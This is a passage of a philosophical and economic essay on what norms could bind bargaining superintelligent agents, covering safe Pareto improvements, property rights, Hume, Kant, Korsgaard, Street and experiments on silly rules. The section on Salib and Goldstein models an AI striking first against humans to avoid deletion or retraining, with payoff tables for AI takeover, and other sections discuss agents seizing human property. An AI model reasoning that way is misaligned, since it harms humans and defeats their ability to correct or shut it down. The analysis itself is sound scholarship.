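Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial answer to such clashes, called safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the agents would have bargained without it, so they don't have to agree on who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. If the agents are competing for an asteroid, the payoffs could look like this:

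| | Paperclip agent presses on | Paperclip agent gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Pi agent presses on** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Pi agent gives way** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each agent might expect the other to give way, in which case neither would accept a compromise. But the paperclip agent also has the option of staying away entirely, which gives the pi agent 8 and itself 0. It would never choose this voluntarily, because giving way is always better for it. The agents can use this option by agreeing to write "press on" or "give way" on slips of paper and letting the slips decide what they do. If the pi agent writes "press on" and the paperclip agent writes "give way", for instance, the paperclip agent stays away and the pi agent pays it 3 out of the 8. If both write "press on", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of actually colliding and a 7 in 12 chance of both giving way. The full set of payoffs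 is:

| | Paperclip agent writes "press on" | Paperclip agent writes "give way" |
|---|---|---|
| **Pi agent writes "press on"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Pi agent writes "give way"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff has moved halfway towards 5, and no outcome is worse for anyone. The strategic problem is the same, because in both games an agent should press on only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is below 1 in 6. So each should expect the other to write whatever it would otherwise have done, and both should prefer using the slips.

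An agent might also change what others can usefully threaten. Oesterheld proposed this in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The pi agent could come to dislike a harmless event, such as the making of a platinum sphere of a certain size, as much as losing a data centre. If making the sphere is no more expensive than burning the data centre, a blackmailer can threaten to make the sphere instead. The pi agent gives in as often as before, but when it refuses, the blackmailer makes the sphere and the data centre survives.

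A third method is renegotiation. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe programs that first bargain as they otherwise would. If their demands clash, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they take it if their proposals match. Under certain assumptions, this leaves neither agent worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demand. For example, if both had demanded 60 per cent, each would get at least 40.

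But making conflict less harmful may encourage agents to demand more. If the paperclip agent expects to get at least 40 whatever happens, it might as well demand 90, which would leave the pi agent with a guarantee of only 10. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to accept such a scheme only if taking part doesn't encourage the other side to raise its demands. How to specify this condition is still an open question.

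A commenter on the agenda thought that smart agents could avoid the problem without any such scheme. For example, if an agent considers an even split fair, it could accept a demand for 60 per cent with a probability slightly below five in six. The other agent would then average less than 50 per cent, and would do better to ask for half. The agenda's author replied that the other agent may have committed itself to 60 per cent before it knew about this policy. The reply seems right, although the policy would still discourage any agent that did know about it from making that demand.

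Safe improvements aren't always available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that they exist in almost any game where the players' interests aren't strictly opposed, but only if the players can sell an outsider a contract that pays according to how they play. The players must also be able to bind themselves jointly, which an agent can't do if it has already locked in an incompatible strategy. According to the agenda, advanced AIs will probably use safe improvements by default, but they or their developers might rule them out by mistake, for instance with a blanket ban on an AI changing its own goals.

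### Who owns what before the bargaining starts

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, who starts with which rights doesn't affect efficiency. Suppose a furnace beside the pi agent's data centre would be worth 30 to the paperclip agent but do 50 of damage. If the pi agent has a right to be free of the heat, it would want at least 50 to allow the furnace, which is more than the paperclip agent would pay. If the paperclip agent has a right to build, the pi agent pays it between 30 and 50 not to. Either way the furnace isn't built, and the rights affect only whether the pi agent has to pay.

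However, somebody must have the right. If nobody does, the paperclip agent could take the pi agent's payment and build the furnace anyway. An agent with no use for a furnace might also plan one just to be paid to cancel it.

Private information hinders bargaining, so the assignment of rights affects efficiency too. In 1987 Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed that the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem can disappear if the parties start as joint owners. Suppose the pi and paperclip agents each own half of the asteroid, and the higher bidder buys the other's half at a price based on the average of their bids. An agent that bids its true value can't end up worse off, because it pays no more than the half is worth to it if it buys, and receives at least that much if it sells. In equilibrium the agent that values the asteroid more always ends up with it. If values are spread evenly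 from 0 to 1, an efficient sale is possible as long as neither agent starts with more than about 79 per cent of the asteroid.

Superintelligent agents would have no legislature to assign these rights unless they created or inherited one. They could negotiate over the rights, but that negotiation would need its own starting point. Without another one, each agent would fall back on what it could win by fighting, as in Fearon's example, and would have the usual reasons to exaggerate its strength. The first assignment would then reflect military power or what each agent already held. Human property registers might serve as a focal point, but only if the agents that did badly out of them expected to lose more than they gained by objecting.

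Two superintelligent agents would do better to assign rights to things that nobody has found yet. Until one of them surveys an asteroid, neither has private information about its value or knows whether it will want to buy or sell. A rule that gives each agent half of every new discovery would be much easier to agree on before the survey than after it.

### Rules that pay for themselves

In the standard example, replacing a single owner with equal shares recovers the 16 per cent of possible gains that would otherwise be lost in each trade. An agent that already owned a whole asteroid would want compensation for giving up half, but agreeing to share future discoveries takes nothing it already has away from either side. Rules that assign shares before anyone owns the asset seem the easiest to justify between peers.

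A disclosure rule is worthwhile when inspections use fewer resources than the conflict they prevent would destroy. In the example about war, if the paperclip agent is equally likely to be weak or strong, the pi agent offers 10, and they fight half the time. Each war destroys 20 in total, so they lose 10 on average, and an inspection that uses less than 10 would be worthwhile. But if the pi agent still made the final offer after an inspection, it would offer 10 to a weak opponent and 50 to a strong one. The paperclip agent would be no better off, so it has no reason to open its defences to inspection unless the rule also gives it part of the gain.

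Limits on threats could prevent the largest losses, since a single clash of commitments might destroy everything the agents are bargaining over. For example, the agents could agree that commitments become binding only after a waiting period, during which each can see the other's commitment and revise its own. That would prevent the clash between two demands for 60 per cent, although the agents might then compete to revise last.

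A ban on threats is harder to write, because the agents have to agree on what a threat is. If the paperclip agent asks for 40 in return for not building its furnace, that is an ordinary sale if it has the right to build, but extortion if the pi agent has the right to be free of the heat.

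## Whether anything beyond mutual advantage binds a superintelligent agent

The pi and paperclip agents have reason to agree on property rights because each can hurt the other and each has something to trade. Humans might be unable to hurt a superintelligent agent and have nothing to trade with it. If norms bind an agent only when they leave it better off, as mutual advantage theories hold, a superintelligent agent could keep every agreement with its peers and still take whatever humans own.

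### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume saw this consequence and accepted it. In the *Enquiry* he imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought we would be bound to treat them gently out of humanity, but would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. They would have no property rights against us and would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. He wouldn't call this arrangement a society, because he thought a society needs some degree of equality.

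Hume thought this was plainly our position towards animals. He added that Europeans' great superiority over the peoples they called Indians had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even humanity.

Gauthier likewise accepted that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Many philosophers treat this as a reason to reject such theories, because it is hard to believe that robbing someone becomes acceptable once he is helpless. But even if they are right, the paperclip agent gains nothing by sparing the helpless, and it lacks the compassion that Hume's weak creatures could hope for.

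### A city run by mice

In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the power to make all the big decisions. The mice vote by running over a board with the options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Anyone could predict that the humans would end up in charge, though not when they would revolt or what form the next government would take. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that superintelligent agents would likewise end up in charge of a world where humans legally own most of the Earth.

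An agent might still respect human property to protect its reputation among other agents. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this, because people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he is a thief. Similarly, an agent could reliably respect other agents' property without respecting that of humans.

This works as long as all the agents draw the line in the same place. Suppose the pi agent is growing faster than the paperclip agent. If the paperclip agent sees the pi agent rob humans, it may conclude that the pi agent robs anyone too weak to resist and will eventually rob it too. The paperclip agent would then have reason to worry about the robbery, but it might respond by arming itself, which would not help the humans.

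Weak beings can have secure property when someone strong cares about them. A baby can inherit a house, and in much of the United States people can leave money in trust for the care of a cat, because other people uphold these arrangements. Humans could be in a similar position if one of ten equally powerful agents cared about them, since the other nine might prefer leaving humans alone to fighting that agent. Humans would then benefit from a bargain between the agents without being party to it.

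### Trade between unequal parties

Humans might not need a protector if they were worth more as trading partners than as victims. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans should give advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They think that present law puts the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma. AI companies own their systems and have good reason to delete or retrain any whose goals differ from theirs, so such a system has good reason to strike first. These are the payoffs they use, with the AI's first:

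| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve this. Humans would then exploit the AI instead of destroying it, and Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans would get 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI would obey, because it would get only 1,000 by fighting back. Humans must get more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, and the AI must get more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work. Humans would also lose whatever the AI gained from the right, so the AI would expect them to take it away.

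A contract benefits both sides. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each sale is worth 3 to each party, so 1,667 sales are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would gain the attacker. A court can enforce a series of such contracts, for example to supply a vaccine in return for computing time. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case.

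Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more sales were needed, but it could weaken their argument more than that. If an agent gives each sale a fraction δ of the weight of the one before, even an endless series of sales is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one sale a day, the agent would have to give a sale a year from now at least 80 per cent of the weight it gives one today. The pi agent might be that patient, but an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible by Friday would attack.

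The resulting game is a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein point out, so both sides attacking is still an equilibrium. Suppose the sales are worth *T* in total to each side, and one side thinks the other will trade with probability *p* and otherwise attack. Trading is then better than attacking if *pT* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 1,000/(*T* − 4,000).

| Sales expected | Value to each side | How sure each side must be that the other will trade |
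|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 50,000 | 150,000 | 0.7% |

When trade is only just worth more than attack, each side would have to be almost certain that the other will trade. A little trust is enough only if both expect a much longer future together. Salib and Goldstein think law can help create that trust, since humans who gave AIs these rights would be showing that they meant to trade.

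### When humans have nothing to sell

Trade can protect humans only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to sell long after AIs become better than humans at every job. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI that wanted only to find prime numbers might similarly hire humans to look after its servers. Its robots could do the work better, but controlling them would use chips that could be finding primes.

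Whether mutual advantage protects humans depends on which resource the AI is short of. Humans don't need computer chips to survive, so an AI that is short of chips can trade them food and electricity. Salib and Goldstein say that if the AI is short of energy, its best plan is to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

A shortage of chips looks temporary for an agent like the pi agent. With enough time, it can use energy and matter to make more chips, and it will then be short of energy and matter, which humans also need. The comparison with the lawyer is also incomplete, because her calculation shows only that hiring the accountant is better for her than doing the work herself. It doesn't show that hiring the accountant is better for her than taking the accountant's house, which the law prevents.

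Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, meaning ones that couldn't be sure of beating humanity. They think this group might include some superintelligent AIs. It excludes an arbitrarily powerful AI, because such an AI would lose very little by attacking and would gain little from trade.

Their example of a war suggests how the argument weakens in between. If two sides are equally strong and war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent. The other two rows of the table use invented figures for stronger AIs.

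| AI's chance of winning | Destroyed by war | AI expects from war | Humans expect from war | Most that humans could keep in peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 81% | 9% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2% |

In this example, mutual advantage supports a smaller share for humans as the AI grows more powerful, but the share reaches zero only when the AI is certain to win without losing anything. Two per cent of the solar system would still be far more than humans have now. But an agent that expected to be stronger next year could promise humans 2 per cent and later have reason to give them only 1. Humans could also try to make the AI lose more in a war, for instance by setting up machines to destroy valuable resources if an AI took over, though a superintelligent agent would presumably look for such machines first.

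### Greater powers elsewhere

An agent that could easily overpower humanity might still not be the most powerful agent. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, calls whatever powers dominate at the largest scale the "cosmic host". They might be distant civilisations, other superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and would then contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

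The host might influence an agent it can't reach by predicting how the agent behaves and then helping or harming things the agent cares about in places the host controls. The paperclip agent wants as many paperclips as possible everywhere, so it might do what the host wants in return for more paperclips in another galaxy.

Suppose that leaving humans their property would reduce the paperclip agent's output by 1 per cent, and that a host that disapproved of robbery would reduce it by 50 per cent if the agent took that property. Sparing humans is worthwhile if the agent thinks the chance of such a host is above 2 per cent. But there might also be a host that disapproves of wasting resources on humans and would reduce output by 50 per cent if the agent spared them. If the agent puts the chance of the first host at 3 per cent and the second at 2 per cent, the expected benefit of sparing humans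 is only 0.5 per cent of output, which is less than the 1 per cent it gives up. Critics of Pascal's wager similarly object that a god might reward unbelief.

For the host to protect humans, all of these must be true:

- Other advanced civilisations exist and reason in ways that the agent can predict.
- They care about what happens in places they don't control. Some might have no interest in their neighbours, or might prefer to hide from them.
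- They want roughly the same things, or can coordinate even though their messages take thousands of years to arrive.
- The agent can find out what they want without hearing from them.
- They want the strong to treat the weak decently.

Bostrom allows that members of the host may work against one another, and he doesn't claim to know what their norms would be. He lists several ways the host might weigh its members' wishes, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of available energy. Humans would do badly under the energy rule, because we use about 20 trillion watts, and a civilisation that captured all the light of a star like the Sun would have roughly 20 trillion times as many votes.

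The host's wishes might not be norms at all. If a single overwhelming power can make everyone obey while giving up almost nothing, nobody can expect anything of it in return. It dominates the others, who obey it for the same reason that Hume's weak creatures would obey us. Humans might be safe under such a power, but only as long as it wanted them to be.

A host of many comparable powers could have real norms, but these might cover only the powers themselves, just as farmers can respect each other's property without owing anything to their hens. If no power knew how it ranked, each would have a selfish reason to protect the weak, since it might one day meet something stronger. Bostrom notes that such reasons may not last. An agent may lose them as it learns more about its position. A superintelligent agent would be better at finding out where it ranked, so superintelligence could weaken this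 reason for restraint.

Bostrom thinks there are also moral reasons to respect the host's norms. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train with people who all want the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to keep it shut. The same reasoning might apply to an agent strong enough to ignore what humans want.

### Kant's holy will

Kant thought that moral requirements bind an agent whether or not anyone can make it comply. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that the moral law must hold for all rational beings, because a law that depended on human nature would not hold necessarily. One of his tests is whether an agent could will that everyone act on its principle. A man who borrows money on a promise he knows he can't keep fails this test. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, so he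 couldn't get a loan by making one.

A holy will, such as God's, always does what the moral law requires. Kant said that "ought" doesn't apply to such a will, because commands are for beings who might do something else. The moral law describes how a holy will acts, much as the law of gravity describes how planets move. A superintelligent agent with a holy will would therefore need no moral commands. It would still follow the moral law, and humans could rely on its promises more safely than on one another's.

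The paperclip agent doesn't have a holy will, so if Kant is right, the moral law commands it as it commands us. Its duties under that law are less clear. In another of Kant's examples, a man who is doing well would rather not help others. Kant says the man can't will a world in which nobody helps anybody, because he will sometimes need help himself. An agent that would never need help could apparently will such a world without contradicting itself, so this argument for a duty to help seems to rest on a human limitation. Kant also held that nobody may treat a rational being merely as a means. That principle would forbid the agent to turn people into paperclips even if it never needed help.

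Kant thought an agent could reason well without noticing the moral law. In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he wrote that the most rational being in the world might use its reason only to get as much as possible of what it wanted, without ever suspecting that there was a moral law. The paperclip agent fits this description well.

### Korsgaard's argument

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), tried to show that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to morality. Her argument goes roughly like this:

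1. An agent that can reflect on its desires can't act on one just because it has it. It must first decide whether the desire gives it a reason.
2. To decide this, it needs some conception of itself that it values, such as being a parent, a doctor or a citizen.
3. It could give up any one of these identities, but it needs to have some identity, and it needs one because it is a reflective agent.
4. So if it values anything, it must value its own nature as a reflective agent, which Korsgaard, like Kant, calls its humanity.
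5. Reasons are public, so one agent's reasons can also be reasons for others.
6. So it must value the humanity of every other agent too.

Many critics reject the fifth step. Korsgaard defends it by comparing reasons to the meanings of words, which Wittgenstein argued could not be private. She imagines a stranger tormenting you. You ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. She thinks he can't go on quite as before, because he now hears your objection as a reason. Critics reply that he can understand your reason without sharing it. For example, a chess player can see why her opponent should take her queen but have no reason to help him do it.

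The pi agent could interpret human claims in the same way. If a farmer says the land is his, the agent learns that he will probably resist, but it may still have no reason to leave.

A machine might not even reach the fifth step, since the pi agent might never ask whether its desire for digits gives it a reason. David Enoch raised a related problem in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if being an agent commits you to morality, we can imagine a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever creates that commitment. Korsgaard's argument gives a shmagent no reason to become an agent, and a shmagent could be just as good at making paperclips.

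Alan Gewirth had argued for a similar conclusion in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He held that every agent must claim a right to freedom and well-being, because it can't act successfully without them, and that consistency then requires it to respect the same right in every other agent. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, notes that A. Kornai later took Gewirth's argument as a starting point for work on the morality of AI. The argument has a gap much like Korsgaard's. The paperclip agent needs freedom to act, but it can need freedom without claiming a right to it, and if it claims no right, consistency doesn't require it to grant one to others.

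### The orthogonality thesis

Hume thought that reasoning alone could not motivate an agent to be moral, contrary to Korsgaard and Gewirth. In the *Treatise* he wrote that a man could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. On his view, a belief leads someone to act only when combined with a desire. If he is right, an agent could know every moral truth and still want only to make paperclips.

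This supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. But he argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some moral beliefs do motivate people by themselves, a strong enough desire for paperclips could still outweigh them, or a very intelligent agent might never form them. An alien mind might also pursue its goal without anything we would recognise as a belief or desire.

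Bostrom can say this because he defines intelligence as only skill in pursuing goals, not good judgement about which goals to have. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner and might book his most painful dental work for Tuesdays.

Armstrong defends a slightly restricted version of the thesis. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent would spend years checking what they were. He argues that anyone who denied the thesis for any other goal would have to believe that no efficient machine with that goal could exist and that no training or evolution could produce one. They would also have to believe that a society would fail to build one even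 if it tried for a million years, with huge resources and every incentive to succeed.

It is very hard to believe all this about making paperclips. Armstrong's argument seems convincing about which machines are possible, but Kant could accept that and deny that such a machine would be fully rational. The thesis also leaves open how likely any particular goal is. A system that learned from human writing might be far more likely to care about promises than one drawn at random from all possible minds. Armstrong says that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

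### Street's dilemma

If moral truths exist independently of what anyone values, the paperclip agent could be making a moral mistake even if it plans perfectly. Sharon Street argued against such truths in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. We tend to think we should protect our children and return favours, and people who thought so left more descendants. If we had evolved as hive-bees did, to use Darwin's example, we would value other things.

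Realists, who believe in independent moral truths, must then say how these truths relate to natural selection, and Street thinks both possible answers are bad. If they are unrelated, selection could have led us to the truth only by an extraordinary coincidence. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If they are related, presumably our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths. Street replies that biology has a simpler explanation. Caring for children leads to more surviving children, whether or not it is true that we ought to care for them.

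She concludes that what an agent has reason to do depends on what it already values. In a later paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she accepts that this applies even to an imaginary Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer, as long as his values are perfectly coherent. The same would be true of a coherent paperclip agent, so we could fight it but couldn't truthfully say it had overlooked a reason to spare us.

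Enoch replies on behalf of realists that if survival is generally good, then natural selection, by pushing our ancestors towards moral beliefs that helped them survive, also pushed them towards beliefs that tend to be true. This would explain the match between moral beliefs and moral truths without a coincidence, even though none of our ancestors was detecting those truths. Street objects that Enoch assumes one moral truth, that survival is good, to show that we can know moral truths. Enoch answers that we also couldn't defend the reliability of our eyesight without trusting some of what we see.

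Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer gave a different reply in 2012. They argued that evolution would not have favoured the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, so if people reach that belief by careful reasoning, evolution can't explain it away. This realist reply matters most for how a superintelligent agent treats humans, because it implies that an agent that ignored human interests would be overlooking something true. But humans may have reached the belief by extending feelings that evolution did give them, which is hard to distinguish from discovering a truth.

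Superintelligent agents might eventually provide some evidence. If agents with different origins and goals all came to think that everyone's good matters equally, Street would have something new to explain. But they would have to reach this view independently, which agents that learned from human books would not have done. Street's dilemma would also apply to superintelligent agents, with training in place of natural selection, because a developer's choice of training methods is unlikely to lead them to moral truths by chance.

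### Being bound and being moved

A requirement can bind an agent that doesn't care about it, just as the law against theft applies to a thief who is indifferent to the law. Yudkowsky's 1998 claim that an objective morality would bind superintelligent beings too was about what they ought to do. Bostrom replied that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, but this was a point about what superintelligent beings would do, so both could be right.

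Philippa Foot showed in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that a rule can apply to someone without giving him a reason to follow it. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation. The rule still applies to a guest who thinks it silly, but he may have no reason to obey it. Foot doubted that morality differed in this respect. Kant and Korsgaard claim that the paperclip agent would be irrational to ignore moral rules, so they must show more than that the rules apply to it.

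Even if they could prove this, humans might not be any safer. The paperclip agent could check the proof, find no mistake in it and go on making paperclips, because it wants paperclips and has no desire to be rational in Kant's sense. In his paper on the cosmic host, Bostrom also distinguishes recognising a reason from acting on it. He expects superintelligences to recognise the reasons for respecting the host's norms, and to comply if those reasons are prudential. If the reasons are moral, he thinks compliance may depend on whether a superintelligence has moral motives.

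A norm can also motivate an agent without binding it. If Street is right, no independent truth requires a superintelligent agent to keep its promises to humans. But its designers might have made it want to keep them, and it would then do so even when it could break them without being punished. That desire would be more useful to the people who depend on those promises than a sound proof that the agent ought to keep them.

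The two questions are linked for an agent that wants to do whatever is right but has no fixed idea of what that is. It would care greatly whether Korsgaard or Street was correct, and it could study the question for longer than all human philosophers combined. If it decided that Korsgaard was correct, it would start to respect humans because it accepted her argument. If it decided that Street was correct, it would conclude that there is no moral truth independent of what agents value, and its behavior would then depend on what else its designers had taught it to want.

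## What would be lost by discarding inherited human norms

If the pi and paperclip agents accept that they need some norms, they could keep the human ones, revise them, or replace them with their own.

Human law already partly covers their asteroid. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming celestial bodies, and a 2015 United States law lets American citizens own what they extract from an asteroid. If the agents kept these rules, neither would own the asteroid, but each could own the metal it dug out. They would have to revise the rules at least slightly, since neither is an American citizen, and they might add a rule about how close to each other they may dig. If they replaced the rules, they might have no concept of ownership.

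### Hayek on knowledge that nobody has

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known argument against replacing inherited rules. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that the facts an economy depends on are scattered among millions of people. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why. He later made a similar claim about rules, notably in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79). Groups try out different customs, and those with better customs grow or attract imitators. The customs that survive therefore reflect more experience than any one person has had, and people can benefit from them without knowing what they are for.

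*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a useful norm that its followers generally can't explain except as a tradition. Some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can kill.

A superintelligent chemist would quickly discover niacin and could then replace the ash with a pill. Hayek's argument is therefore weak for rules whose reasons anyone can rediscover by studying the world. Other reasons are harder to recover. A village might forbid building below a certain line on a hillside because of a single flood long ago. If such floods come once in 1,000 years on average, 50 years of perfect records have about a 95 per cent chance of containing none. An agent might still find evidence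 of the old flood in the sediment, but only if it thought to look. Other rules depend on what people want and expect, which keeps changing and which people sometimes hide.

Hayek also argued, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), that a mind can fully explain only things less complex than itself. If he was right, a superintelligent agent might understand a human village completely, but not a society of agents as complex as itself. Agents in such a society would have good reason to trust rules that had worked for a long time. But human rules have been tested only on humans, so they are not based on any experience of how superintelligent agents treat one another.

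Some rules also remain useful after their original reasons have gone. American presidents used to take office in March, four months after the election, partly because news and people travelled slowly in the eighteenth century. Railways and the telegraph removed that reason, and a constitutional amendment of 1933 moved the date to January. The amendment kept a shorter gap because a new president still needs time to choose a cabinet. An agent that knew only about the slow travel and news might have abolished the gap entirely.

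Levine and colleagues, who treat rules as stored bargains, mention an "emergency vehicles only" sign that stays up after the emergency is over. An agent that knew what the sign was for could ignore it, as most people would.

Hayek thought that law made by judges could develop in a bad direction and need a legislature to correct it. He objected to redesigning the whole system at once, and thought we should judge each rule by how well it fits with the others. His argument therefore supports revising human norms more than it supports keeping them all.

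### Rules that seem to do nothing

Unlike the ash, some rules have no hidden purpose, but they may still be useful. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule silly if nobody else directly gains when someone follows it. One example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, which they decorate only with dark feathers and keep warm in smoke. On nine trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him.

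Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules show people whether their group still enforces its rules. They simulated groups of 100 members, some of whom were punishers. In each meeting between two members, an outsider could break a rule against one of them, and obeyed only if the other was a punisher. If the rule was important, the targeted member gained 1 when the outsider obeyed and lost 1 when he didn't. If the rule was silly, the targeted member gained and lost nothing. Members therefore benefited from staying in the group only if more than half of them were punishers. They didn't know the true proportion, but they learned from each meeting and could leave permanently.

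Silly rules added meetings in which members could see whether another member was a punisher without putting anything important at risk. Suppose that 60 per cent of members are punishers, and that someone judges the group by the majority of those she has observed. After one observation, she has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the group isn't worth staying in. That chance falls to about 27 per cent after nine observations and about 2 per cent after 99.

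The researchers tried three situations. In all of them, members began by estimating that 60 per cent were punishers.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Members' confidence in their estimate | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | High | More groups shrank or collapsed |
| Unfounded doubt | 60% | Low | More groups survived, if the rules were cheap |
| Real decline | 40% | Low | Members left sooner, as they should, if the rules were cheap |

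The stable groups suffered because punishers gave up a little at every meeting to show that they would punish. They gained nothing from this because they already knew what they could have learned from the silly rules.

Superintelligent agents might have better ways to get this information. If the pi agent could read the part of the paperclip agent's code that punishes cheats, it wouldn't need to watch how the paperclip agent reacted to the wrong feathers. Agents that couldn't inspect each other might find it worthwhile to have a few pointless rules that were easy to follow, although they could also stage tests. But machines that ignored silly rules might harm a human group, because people would learn less about whether their neighbours still upheld the important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this possibility about self-driving cars but didn't settle it.

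### The harmless berry

Köster and colleagues found another use for silly rules. They put eight agents at a time in a small simulated world with berries of 24 colours, each berry worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, every berry that agent ate was worth only 1 point. The agents learned only by trial and error, so the delay made it very hard for them to tell which berry had poisoned them.

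One version had no rules, and the agents never learned to avoid the poison. In another, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that hit it with a "punishing beam" gained 15 points while the offender lost 35. An agent that hit an innocent one lost 20 points. A third version added a taboo on a harmless berry, with the same punishment.

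The agents with two taboos ate fewer poisonous berries than those with one. Early in training, they had twice as many offences on which to practise punishment, so they learned to punish sooner. Once punishment was reliable, they learned to avoid both berries. Some groups with one taboo later went back to punishing innocent agents, while those with two did not.

The second taboo also led to losses, since every justified punishment destroyed 20 points. Groups with two taboos scored significantly higher in total only in the third and fourth of ten stages of training. The researchers supplied the taboos, so the experiment doesn't show how a group would develop one. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, PNAS, 2022) is a later version of the study.

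Practice at punishing seems unlikely to matter to a superintelligent agent, which would not need thousands of attempts to learn how to do it. Because this practice helps slow learners, it belongs with the rules that compensate for limitations. But information about whether others will enforce a rule is useful to any agent, however intelligent, that can't get it another way.

### Whether machines can pick up a silly rule

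More recently, researchers have tested whether language models can learn a group's arbitrary rules from its behaviour. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a newcomer discuss exam questions with two other agents that followed a hidden rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others refused to share their reasoning. Newcomers given only a record of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even with the help of a leading model. Telling them to look for a norm helped considerably.

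The researchers then gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and the better they followed the real rule, the more habits they copied. When the habits were burdensome, such as writing a sonnet before answering within a 200-word limit, the newcomers got worse at both answering the questions and following the rule. Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite evidence that they copy fewer when copying is burdensome.

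In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated places such as a café and a post office. Each model had 200 steps to discover a rule, such as which door to leave by or what shape of queue to form. A red cross appeared on anyone who had just broken the rule. The model then had to run errands there and in a new place without breaking it. The best model completed its errands without a violation 55.3 per cent of the time. Models sometimes learned from their own red crosses but learned little from other people's.

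These difficulties make it hard to get today's agents to keep human norms, since people have never written most of them down. An agent that can't tell a norm from a habit will preserve too much, and one that learns only from its own punishments will offend people before it learns what to avoid. Superintelligent agents would presumably be much better at learning human norms, but they would also have to want to keep them.

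### Norms as the products of a community

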